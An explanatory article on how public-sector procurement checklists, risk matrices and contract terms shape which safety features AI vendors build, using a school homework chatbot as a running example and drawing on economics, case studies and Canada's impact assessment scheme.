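# How public-sector procurement checklists shape which AI safety properties get built

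## What are procurement checklists, and how do public bodies use them to buy AI?

Public procurement is how governments, schools and other public bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers. They get much of their AI this way. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in technology roles, and found that five of the cities had no capacity to build their own AI. These cities buy AI under the same general rules they use to buy pencils and school buses.

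A procurement checklist is any fixed list of requirements or questions that a buyer uses to decide whether it may buy a product. It can be a grid of risks, a spreadsheet, a questionnaire, a demand for a certificate or a set of standard contract clauses. For an AI system, some items concern safety properties, which are features of the product or its maker that make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include a content filter and a complaints procedure at the company that sells the filter.

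### From stated need to monitoring

A group of schools in England might want to buy a chatbot to help pupils with homework. The *AI Buyers Guidance* from the Crown Commercial Service, the UK government's central purchasing body, sets out four stages for such a purchase: planning, publication, selection and award, and contract management.

The schools begin by writing down what the chatbot is for. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that "AI-powered" is not an adequate requirement because it does not tell buyers what they are getting. The firm recommends a one-page brief that states the use, what success looks like and, where relevant, how much error the buyer will accept. Then the schools list what could go wrong, usually in a risk matrix, a grid that scores each risk using a few bands for likelihood and a few for severity. US federal agencies also list risks early. In a White House budget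 office memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told them to bring together staff from several specialisms to help draw up an initial list of risks before the agency studies the market.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *3. Threshold assessment*, published a typical matrix for government AI projects. It has five bands on each side and a rating of low, medium or high in every cell. A single medium rating triggers a full assessment, unless the project team narrows the project or adds controls until every risk comes out low. (A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm.)

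Next the schools publish a tender notice, the public invitation to bid, along with documents that set out their requirements. US cities use a similar document, the request for proposals. The compliance spreadsheet is used at this stage. It has a row for each risk or requirement, with the control that addresses it and the vendor's evidence. The schools may also attach a questionnaire about the data behind the model and the tests the vendor ran. Some US cities borrow theirs from the FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The schools may also ask for a certificate, in which an outside organisation confirms that the product or the company meets a standard. How much of this a buyer pursues depends on the purchase. In *Key questions to ask*, the Open Contracting Partnership offers buyers dozens of questions on topics such as bias, logging and accidents, but notes that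 procurement staff who buy off-the-shelf AI will mostly deal with licensing and access.

Evaluators then compare the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. IT staff usually review security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They do not typically ask whether the product does what the vendor claims. This habit comes from buying ordinary software, which buyers tend to assume has been programmed correctly.

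The winning bidder signs a contract, which both sides tend to draft from their lawyers' existing templates. All seven cities had a template for IT purchases, with terms such as minimum standards of data security. Purchasing authorities now encourage buyers to add AI terms. Buying for Victoria, in *Navigating AI procurement*, tells that Australian state's buyers to ensure contract clauses address the AI risks they have identified, and the Australian Government Solicitor, in *Legal update no. 327*, describes federal model clauses for custom-built systems such as website chatbots. Contracts in the United States seem to contain fewer such terms. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Cybersecurity accounted for 3.0%,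 transparency for 5.3%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These figures don't measure how strong each provision is, so they show little about how well the contracts protect anyone.

After signing the contract, the buyer has to monitor how the system performs. Buying for Victoria advises buyers to check for drift (a model's performance changing over time), bias and false output, and to review the risk assessment periodically, for instance every quarter. Vendors do not always help with this monitoring. One US city bought a gunshot detector from a company that supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so the staff had to devise their own measures.

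### One row of a compliance spreadsheet

A complete row for the school chatbot might look like this. The row is invented, but the control comes from the product safety standards that England's Department for Education published in *Generative AI* (2026), and the ratings follow the Australian grid.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Control | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil tells the chatbot about thoughts of self-harm and no adult finds out | Possible | Severe | The chatbot detects signs of distress, directs the pupil to human help and alerts the school's safeguarding lead | Results of the vendor's tests on sample conversations; record of a trial alert reaching the school | Medium |

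The risk cell names an event and the people it would hurt. "Safeguarding" alone would be too vague for anyone to test.

The assessor judges likelihood and severity before taking the new control into account. A likelihood of "possible", the middle of five bands, and a consequence of "severe", the top band, together give a rating of high. The Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors to choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree (*3. Inherent risk assessment*).

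In the control cell, the vendor describes what it has built. The Department for Education is fairly exact about this control, and its signs of distress include mentions of suicide, bursts of use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. The product should respond in tiers, from linking to a support page to alerting the safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection. It should also require the school to enter the lead's contact details during set-up, and should confirm them before the chatbot goes live.

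Evidence is whatever gives the buyer reason to believe the claim in the control cell. In this row, the test results help show whether the software detects distress, while the trial alert shows that a message reaches a real person at this school. A chatbot could pass the tests and still fail the trial alert because someone mistyped an email address.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the control is in place. On the Australian grid, a severe harm never rates below medium, and it rates medium only if the assessor lowers the likelihood two bands, from "possible" to "rare", because at "unlikely" it is still high. A school that accepts "medium" here has therefore accepted the claim that the detector misses very little. The label also depends on the grid. The University of Edinburgh's *Introducing AI in our learning technology* multiplies likelihood and consequence scores, each from 1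 to 5, so a harm with the lowest likelihood and the worst consequence scores 5, which counts as low.

### Three groups of safety properties

A full spreadsheet for the chatbot would have dozens of rows, and the safety properties in them fall into three groups.

Account and data security covers who can get into the system and what happens to the information in it. For example, the Department for Education expects administrators to be able to set each user's permissions, and vendors not to train models on personal data without a lawful basis.

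A second group consists of the vendor's organisational processes. Examples from the same standards are a formal complaints mechanism and child-safety training for the technical team.

Behavioural properties are about what the AI says or does in use. The chatbot should resist "jailbreaking", which means users' attempts to get it to produce material its makers have prohibited, and it should not flatter pupils by telling them every idea is brilliant.

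Checklists do not always keep these groups apart. The department lists jailbreaking under security, beside passwords and bug fixes. An administrator can confirm a password rule in a few minutes by looking at the settings, but testing resistance to jailbreaking requires people to try many ways of getting around the restrictions, and a new version of the model may behave differently. A buyer can read the records of a process without learning much about how well the staff follow it.

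### Gates, scores and contract terms

The same requirement can enter a purchase in three ways, and each puts a different kind of pressure on the vendor.

A gate is a requirement that a product must meet before anyone can buy it. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer may set "conditions of participation" and must disregard a bid from any supplier that does not meet them. One failure rules a supplier out even if it meets every other condition, as the Welsh Government notes in its *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* (2024). These conditions concern the supplier's legal and financial capacity and technical ability. The buyer can also apply a gate to the product itself by stating a mandatory requirement, or by announcing in advance that failing a particular criterion disqualifies the bid.

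A scored criterion earns points, and the buyer must indicate beforehand how much each one counts. Points can make up for one another. If safety carries 10% of the marks and price 40%, a vendor can score nothing on safety and still win with a cheap enough bid. Gates have the opposite limitation, since clearing one by a wide margin brings no extra credit in the final comparison. (Buyers may score the conditions earlier on, to draw up a shortlist.)

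A contract term binds the vendor after the buyer has chosen. It can cover conduct that nobody could observe at the time of the bid, such as how quickly the vendor repairs a fault the following year, but it depends on the buyer noticing a breach and being willing to act on it. For jailbreaking, a gate might require the system to pass a named test, a scored criterion might award up to ten marks for the test result, and a contract term might oblige the vendor to fix any reported bypass within five days.

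In all three cases the proof can come from the vendor or from someone else. Self-attestation is a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Teachmate, for example, says 2,300 schools use its AI platform for teachers. In January 2026 it published a table showing how it meets each of the Department for Education's standards (Teachmate, 2026). Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department to develop those standards. The table may well be accurate, but a school that relies on it has only the vendor's account.

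In an outside assessment, someone other than the vendor examines the product or the company. British buyers may require evidence that a third party can verify, but the Welsh Government cautions that site visits, samples and audits suit only some purchases, because the burden on suppliers must be proportionate. Certificates reduce that burden because many buyers can rely on a single examination. FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them, works this way.

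### Why public buyers rely on lists

A public body has to treat bidders equally and be able to show that it did, whereas a private company can pick a supplier because its manager liked the demonstration. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that standard procedures make purchasing more efficient and help to prevent corruption. Officials have less room to favour a friend if every bidder answers the same questions and every evaluator uses the same scale.

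Checklists also help officials when a losing bidder complains. British buyers must publish "clear, measurable and specific" criteria in advance, so an official who has followed them can point to a written reason for each decision. This favours requirements that two evaluators would score the same way. "Holds a current certificate" is easy to score, but buyers would have to do a good deal of work to make "responds sensibly to a distressed child" scorable.

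Public bodies are also short of expertise. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that access to subject matter experts was among the main difficulties that agencies reported in buying AI. The shortage is worse in cities, where one procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." A list written by experts helps somebody in that position, provided there is one list to follow. In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) found that local councils had to piece together scattered guidance and law, and work out for themselves what terms such as fairness meant in practice.

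### AI that enters without a purchase

All of this assumes that a public body runs a tender. Most purchasing rules exempt small sums because officials have long used price as a rough measure of risk, and a great deal of AI is cheap or free. City employees can sign up for ChatGPT or put a subscription on a government purchasing card, and in some cities they don't have to tell anyone. Price is a poor measure of the risk from these tools. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool whose vendor could have collected residents' information and used it to improve its models. Companies also donate systems, as Palantir did when it gave New Orleans predictive policing software. Some governments "piggyback" on a contract that another public body has already negotiated, often without adding their own terms.

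AI added through updates is even harder to catch, because the buyer may have signed the contract years before the AI existed. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Federal rules deliberately leave part of this gap open, because Vought exempted common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Vought also warned agencies that contractors will increasingly use AI where the government does not expect it, and told agencies to consider when to demand disclosure.

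Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal tenders. They base this on interviews in seven cities, a sample that leans towards large ones, and did not count purchases, so "most" is an informed impression. It is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to improve AI through better tender documents. Three of the cities have set up a separate AI review that can also cover free tools, and one built it into the online system that handles all its purchases. In cities with no central system, IT staff may learn about a tool only after a colleague has bought it. The University of Edinburgh applies its risk scores to AI features that could be turned on in its learning software.

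## How can a buyer's checklist change what an AI vendor builds?

A checklist influences a vendor only when a sale depends on it, so it doesn't affect free tools or surprise updates that bypass tenders. Where there is a tender, the influence can be considerable. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes procurement as the main way public bodies set requirements for their systems and govern their suppliers.

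### From a row to a work plan

Suppose one row of the English schools' spreadsheet for their homework chatbot requires single sign-on, which lets pupils and staff log in with their existing school accounts. A salesperson at a small vendor reads the tender and tells the product manager that this row is a gate, so the company cannot bid without the feature. The product manager can now put a price on the feature, based on the value of the contract. Engineers estimate the time needed, and the work goes into the next quarter's plan ahead of work that has no such price. Much of the checklist's effect therefore happens before the schools open the bids.

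A single buyer that adds an unusual checklist item may lose a bidder. Vendors will find the same item much harder to ignore if it appears in forty tenders, which is a good reason for public bodies to share their checklists. Buyers can also offer rewards other than the contract. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), researchers asked whether badges, preferred listing in a marketplace or faster contract processing would give vendors enough reason to complete the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

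Engineers' time is limited, so a row that gets one thing built usually delays something else. Say the vendor has 100 engineer-days in the quarter. Single sign-on takes 30 and makes it possible to win a contract worth £200,000. Another customer will pay £60,000 for a link to its electronic mark book, which takes 45. The team would also like to spend 60 days on conversations about self-harm: collecting realistic examples, building a detector and testing what the chatbot does when a pupil only hints at the subject. No row covers that work. (All these figures are invented.)

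Single sign-on leaves the vendor 70 days in the quarter, which is enough for the self-harm work with ten days to spare. But the vendor spends 45 of those days on the mark book and the other 25 on fixing bugs, so the self-harm work doesn't get done that quarter.

Now the schools add a second requirement. Before a vendor can bid, its product must pass a test, run by someone else, on sample conversations about self-harm.

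| Work | Days with no row on self-harm | Days with a tested row |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | 30 | 30 |
| Conversations about self-harm | 0 | 60 |
| Mark book link | 45 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | 25 | 10 |

The vendor gives up £60,000 to keep its chance at £200,000. It also cuts bug fixing by 15 days, and since no row covers bug fixing either, some of the neglect has only shifted there. If the schools' contract were worth £50,000, the vendor would do better to build the mark book link and not bid. The schools would then have one fewer product to choose from, and the vendor's other customers would still have a chatbot that handles self-harm badly.

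This result depends heavily on the test. If the row had only required the vendor to say that its product "addresses self-harm", an engineer could have met it in an afternoon by adding a link to a helpline. A scored criterion would have had a weaker effect than a gate, because the vendor could have skipped the 60 days' work and cut its price to earn the same marks, if that cost less.

### The multitask problem

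Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the general theory of this problem. They studied a "principal" who pays an "agent" for work with several parts, some of which the principal can measure better than others. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills that appear in tests. A stronger incentive produces more effort, and when the work has several parts, it also moves effort between them.

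In the simplest version there are two tasks, and the principal can measure only the first. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. As long as the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one task gets when the agent does more of the other. The denominator lowers the rate when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r).

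The numerator matters most here. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the principal should pay less for the measured task as the value of the displaced work rises. The best rate can be zero. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the principal should pay more for the measured task. For instance, a vendor that builds a conversation log to satisfy an auditor also gets examples of how distressed pupils write.

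Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home renovation. The homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. In their model, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, because any such bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. A builder on a flat fee is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can decide.

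A buyer can therefore encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it directly or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Schools can't easily do without single sign-on, but they can delete checklist rows of little value, each of which takes up engineers' time. The builder's case also assumes that people do some good work without being paid specifically for it, which is truer of some vendors than others. A vendor whose staff worry about pupils, or about a scandal, may do the self-harm work even if the spreadsheet doesn't include it. The theory predicts the direction of the pressure on such a company but not its size.

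### One product or two editions

A vendor that builds a feature for a public buyer may give it to every customer or keep it in a separate government edition.

Microsoft took the first course with Dutch schools and universities. SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, and the justice ministry's vendor management office assessed the data protection risks of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. They found four high risks, and in December 2024 SURF advised school boards not to use the product for the time being, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). Microsoft then made changes on all four points. De Ranitz, the company's public sector lead, wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the changes would benefit all its commercial customers. SURF also said that all users benefited, according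 to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025).

The improvements were modest. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lowered two of the four risks to medium and the other two to low, but noted that some of Microsoft's measures could not yet be verified. Some of what Microsoft supplied was information, such as fuller documentation and an explanation of why some fields were empty in the records that people receive when they request their data. Microsoft did not shorten the 18 months for which it may keep diagnostic data. Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) described that limit as a general policy for Microsoft 365 services, and it was still one of two medium risks in May 2026. This may be because all customers share the same product. Any change made for the Dutch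 applies to everyone, so improvements spread widely, but the vendor has more reason to refuse expensive ones.

Vendors often build separate products for US federal agencies. Atlassian, which makes project management software, has a government cloud that only US agencies and their contractors may use, according to *Why Cloud, Why Now?*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft. JD Supra's *FedRAMP Rewritten* called such separation common practice at the time of a 2024 reform that tried to discourage it. In that reform, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, Young (2024), then director of the White House budget office, wrote that FedRAMP should not require or encourage separate federal products. Young argued that the government benefits from the money and rapid development that companies put into their main products, and that security improvements made for FedRAMP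 should reach all customers. Some agencies may not welcome this, since an analysis on LexBlog suggested that they probably regard government-only clouds as more secure.

The choice depends partly on the kind of requirement. A stricter password rule takes little code and can go to everyone, whereas a rule about who may run the servers, or where they are located, would raise the cost of serving every customer. It also depends on whether other customers would want the change and whether the public contract is large enough to pay for a second edition. Our chatbot vendor could not maintain two products for £200,000. It would probably add the self-harm alert to its single product as an optional setting, since a company that buys the chatbot for staff training has no safeguarding lead to receive the alerts. All customers would then have the alert available, but it would protect only those who turned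 it on.

### Evidence from green buildings and open-source code

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, measured whether a public purchasing rule can change what private customers buy. They studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always LEED. LEED is a private certification scheme that awards points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land. The cities' rules did not apply to private developers.

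Cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had no rule, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a proxy for green tastes. From 2001 to 2008, private developers in the cities with a rule registered about 2.1 more LEED projects for each year the rule had existed, an increase of roughly 30%. The increase was about 12% in neighbouring cities without a rule of their own.

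They argue that the rules broke a deadlock. Developers were waiting for architects and builders who knew the standard, who were in turn waiting for developers to want it. When a city promised to build to LEED, these professionals had a reason to qualify, and more of them did. Publicity should have had a larger effect in greener cities, and lower prices should have had a larger effect in small markets, but the data showed neither pattern.

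When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after adoption, the increase in cities with a rule was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in neighbouring cities was significant. They also counted registrations, which are statements of intent to seek a certificate, and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

Simcoe and Toffel were cautious about applying the finding elsewhere because government is an unusually large customer in construction, LEED was just becoming the dominant standard, and green buildings brought their owners higher rents. An education vendor may depend on public buyers as heavily as a builder does, but a company that sells a general-purpose model worldwide does not. AI testing is young, as LEED was, so testers and auditors may also be waiting for steady demand. The self-harm work has no obvious equivalent to higher rents, and might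 not attract a single corporate customer. However, a vendor can copy a finished software feature to every customer at almost no cost, while somebody has to pay for each green building separately. Simcoe and Toffel also warned that a gate may lead a supplier that would have gone well beyond the threshold to settle just above it.

*Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) found a similar effect in software. It examined a 2012 French directive that told government departments to favour open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Compared with other European countries, France contributed 50,000 to 57,000 more pieces of code a month to public projects on GitHub, the main website for such work. Italy introduced a very similar law at almost the same time but never enforced it, and Nagle found no comparable benefit there. This suggests that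 a written preference achieves little until buyers act on it, although code contributions are weak evidence about safety.

### When the vendor rents its model

Many companies that sell AI to schools and councils rent the model inside their product from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The vendor's application sends text to the model over the internet and receives text back. The vendor can give the model standing instructions, filter what goes in and comes out, switch to another model and sometimes pay for limited extra training. It usually cannot inspect the original training data or alter the model directly, and it may have to move to a new version when the provider retires the old one.

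In our example, the vendor could use the 60 days to build a detector that reads pupils' messages and alerts an adult, because it controls that part of the product. It could do less about a model that grows more agreeable over a long conversation. The vendor can instruct the model not to do this, but has to test the instruction again whenever the model changes. If a checklist row concerns training data, the vendor can do little except pass on what the model's provider has published.

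When a vendor builds on another company's model, a checklist row changes that model only if its provider is under pressure, either from a large public buyer that deals with it directly or from many business customers making the same demand. Vendors have more control when the developer lets anyone download and retrain the model, as some do. But a small vendor may still lack the money and skill to retrain it, and the developer may not have disclosed the training data.

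### Requirements that nobody could check

A checklist item also puts little pressure on vendors if nobody can tell whether a product meets it. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined how far experts could check an AI system against the technical items in two procurement checklists, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*. They assumed that the buyer had all the experts it needed. They sorted the items into seven groups, such as data checks, monitoring and privacy, and for each group separated what researchers could already do from what required new technical work and what required help from fields such as law.

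Shen and colleagues concluded that experts had only some of the necessary tools. The Canadian directive, for example, requires tests for unintended bias in data, and a specialist with a labelled dataset can measure whether some groups are missing from it. For large models whose developers had not disclosed their training data, Shen and colleagues left open whether any check that used only the model would be enough. Monitoring was fairly easy once somebody had chosen a number to watch, but watching many numbers could give engineers too many false alarms to handle. The directive also requires a "meaningful explanation" when a system denies someone a benefit. Researchers could find the smallest change to an applicant's details that would reverse the decision, but to do so they need a measure of distance, which is hard to define for images or text. Shen and colleagues also described evaluating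 large language models accurately as an unresolved problem.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this was a list of the unmeasured tasks in 2023. Some of the gaps have since narrowed, most usefully in testing how language models behave. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, free software that lets vendors and buyers run the same tests on different models. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's output, but only for models whose data is public. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is not enough for the bias tests in the Canadian directive. Shen and colleagues also thought the two checklists had too little on how people would work with the system. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector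 Procurements* addresses that problem with a classification of requirements that buyers could verify.

### Did the checklist cause the feature?

Suppose the chatbot vendor releases single sign-on three months after the schools publish their tender. The tender may have prompted the release, or the vendor may have already planned to build the feature for large companies, which want it too. In that case, the checklist row changed nothing or only brought the work forward. The same doubt applies to any feature that both public and corporate customers want, including many in FedRAMP's criteria for AI services and in school standards.

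The Copilot case shows how easily an observer could mistake the cause of a product change. By September 2025 Microsoft had added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of workplace messages. Kimmijser credits the filter to talks with works councils, which represent employees, around the world. Anyone who had only the dates might credit Dutch public bodies, which were then pressing Microsoft about inaccurate personal data and whose assessment discussed the filter. Yet Privacy Company gave the lack of any option to disable or adjust the filter as one reason for keeping a risk at medium.

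Several kinds of evidence would help to settle such cases:

- Timing helps if the vendor began the work after the requirement appeared. A release date is weaker evidence than an internal plan, and vendors may start early if they hear that a rule is coming. In the neighbouring Californian cities, professionals were already qualifying for LEED at a faster rate before the rules took effect.
- Differences between regimes are stronger evidence. The same vendor might offer a feature in a country that requires it and leave it out elsewhere, or vendors that sell to schools might build something that similar vendors do not. An unenforced rule like Italy's makes a useful comparison.
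- A product made for one buyer is good evidence that the buyer's demand created it. Nobody outside the US government and its contractors can use Atlassian's government cloud, so corporate demand can't explain why that edition exists. The features inside it may still have come from the ordinary product.
- Unusual details can point to a particular list. A chatbot that refuses to go live until a school confirms its safeguarding lead's email address probably owes that step to a school requirement.
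- Withdrawal is informative too. If the buyer deletes a row and the vendor stops maintaining the feature, the row was probably what kept it going.
- A vendor's own explanation counts for something, particularly if engineers wrote it down when they made the decision. Public statements deserve more caution, because a company that wants government business has a reason to tell officials that it listened to them.

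## What does a risk matrix measure, and when does it mislead?

Somebody has to judge how much a risk matters before it gets its own row in the English schools' spreadsheet. Public bodies usually make that judgment with a risk matrix. The rating also affects vendors, because a buyer is more likely to write a gate or a contract term for a risk it has rated high, and may leave a low-rated risk out of the tender.

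### From two estimates to a colour

A risk matrix starts from likelihood, the chance that an event happens in a given period, and severity, the harm it does if it happens. Their product is the expected loss, the average harm per period if the same situation recurred many times.

The assessor usually records a band for each quantity rather than the quantity itself. In the University of Edinburgh's matrix, the rating is the product of the two band numbers, while the Australian government's matrix gives the rating in a table. Either way, the risk falls in a cell whose colour sets its priority. In the oil industry's usual scheme, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means that somebody must act.

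The band numbers in a risk matrix are only labels, so multiplying them does not give an expected loss, even though the calculation looks similar. Suppose each band stands for a likelihood or severity ten times that of the band below, a sensible choice for a scale that covers both typing errors and deaths. A risk in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 then has ten times the expected loss of a risk in bands 2 and 3, but it gets a score of 5 while the smaller risk gets a 6.

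### How a matrix reverses two risks

A risk matrix can mislead even when its bands are equally wide. Suppose two risks are compared on a matrix where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, in five bands each 0.2 wide.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3 and 3 | 9 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.79 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 0.308 |

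The matrix ranks A above B, even though B has almost twice the expected loss. A is just above the bottom of its likelihood and severity bands, and B is just below the top of its own, so rounding makes B look less risky on both scales. If A were a chatbot that garbles homework answers and B one that overlooks a pupil in distress, a vendor working down the list would fix the homework answers first.

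In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such errors are built into the method. He examined the mathematics of matrices that national and international standards had helped to spread, and found little research on whether they improved decisions. One of his examples, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), concerns fuel leaks rated under a US military standard.

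Poor resolution is another fault of risk matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists Cox's finding that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. On the five-band grid above, a harm of severity 0.9 scores 5 whether its likelihood is 0.001 or 0.19. A school that looked only at the scores would treat the two risks as equal, although the second expected loss is 190 times the first.

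A risk matrix performs worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier events are milder. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. For example, a matrix might divide each scale into two bands at 0.5, rating a risk "low" if both its bands are low and "medium" if one is high. Suppose severity runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is then "low", with an expected loss of 0.14, while a risk with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 is "medium", with an expected loss of 0.035. The matrix ranks every such pair of "low" and "medium" risks in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

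This line was chosen to make the matrix fail. A matrix will mostly rank risks correctly when likelihood and severity rise together. But with AI products, the more severe harms tend to be less likely. A homework chatbot, for example, makes small mistakes every day but very rarely contributes to a tragedy.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need in order to avoid the grossest errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the argument for project managers. There are three conditions:

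- Every risk in the top category must have a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom category. Cox calls this weak consistency.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity must not carry a risk straight from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
- Cells that cover similar expected losses should have the same colour, as far as the grid allows.

These conditions determine much of the colouring. The lowest likelihood band includes events that almost never happen, whose expected loss is close to zero however severe they are. If any cell in that column were red, the top category would contain some of the smallest risks on the grid. On a grid with at least three bands a side, every cell in the lowest likelihood column and the lowest severity row must be green, and the column and row next to them can't contain any red.

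The Australian government's grid breaks both rules, since it rates a severe harm medium even when "rare" and high when "unlikely". Edinburgh's matrix rates a rare, severe harm low, which complies for that cell. This is little reason to think Edinburgh protects its students better, because Cox's standard is expected loss, and a public body may reasonably care more about a rare catastrophe than its expected loss implies. The Australian grid makes sense as a policy of caution about severe harm, but it will mislead an assessor who reads it as a ranking by expected loss.

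Most departures from Cox's conditions probably have no such justification. A later review of matrices in use, summarised by JPT, found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells "less risky" than some yellow ones. Many practitioners had taken the ranges from their company's best-practice documents. The review doesn't establish how many bad decisions followed.

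### Why AI makes the inputs worse

Everything so far assumes that the assessor knows the true likelihood and severity and loses information only by rounding them. For AI, the estimates themselves are unreliable.

Risk matrices can mislead partly because users lack base rates, the records of how often something has happened before. Weather services also use matrices to decide when to issue warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes familiar problems with this approach, including potentially perverse warnings and no objective way to evaluate them. The paper's solution relies on probabilistic forecasts, which a weather service can compare with the weather that follows. A school has nothing comparable for a chatbot released last spring. The vendor's logs are of limited help, because a cry for help that the detector missed produces no alert to count.

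Likelihood also depends on who uses the product and how much. Suppose the chatbot seriously mishandles one conversation in 100,000 (an invented rate). A pilot with 50 pupils, each holding five conversations a week for 38 weeks, has about a 9% chance of at least one such failure in the year. With 1,000 pupils, the chance is about 85%. The software is identical, but the risk has moved from the bottom of the likelihood scale to the top. An assessor thinking of one conversation will choose "rare" even for the larger school. Misuse is harder to estimate, since a method of jailbreaking the chatbot can spread through a year group in an afternoon.

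The model may also change after the assessor has scored it. Once a provider retires the version that a vendor rents, the likelihood estimates describe a product that no longer exists. The Canadian federal government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications. That works if the department hears about the change and recognises it as significant. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the AI safety group AIGS Canada asked for continuous monitoring of advanced systems as well.

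### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has gone further than most governments in scoring AI risk numerically. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making is mandatory for federal institutions, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, and covers any system they buy or build that makes or supports decisions about people's rights, benefits or interests. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). Before a system goes live, the institution must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

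The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version dated May 2026, is a questionnaire rather than a grid, but it works on the same principle as a risk matrix. It turns judgements into points, sorts the total into a few bands and attaches consequences to each band.

The department first answers 65 questions about risk, which produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Up to 55 of these points come from questions about data and up to 52 from questions about the impact on people. The rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions cover consultation and measures for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and produce a mitigation score of up to 77 points.

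The department deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, and deducts nothing otherwise. The result, as a share of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies, and the level determines some of the department's duties.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Final decision | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None above the programme |
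| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None above the programme |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

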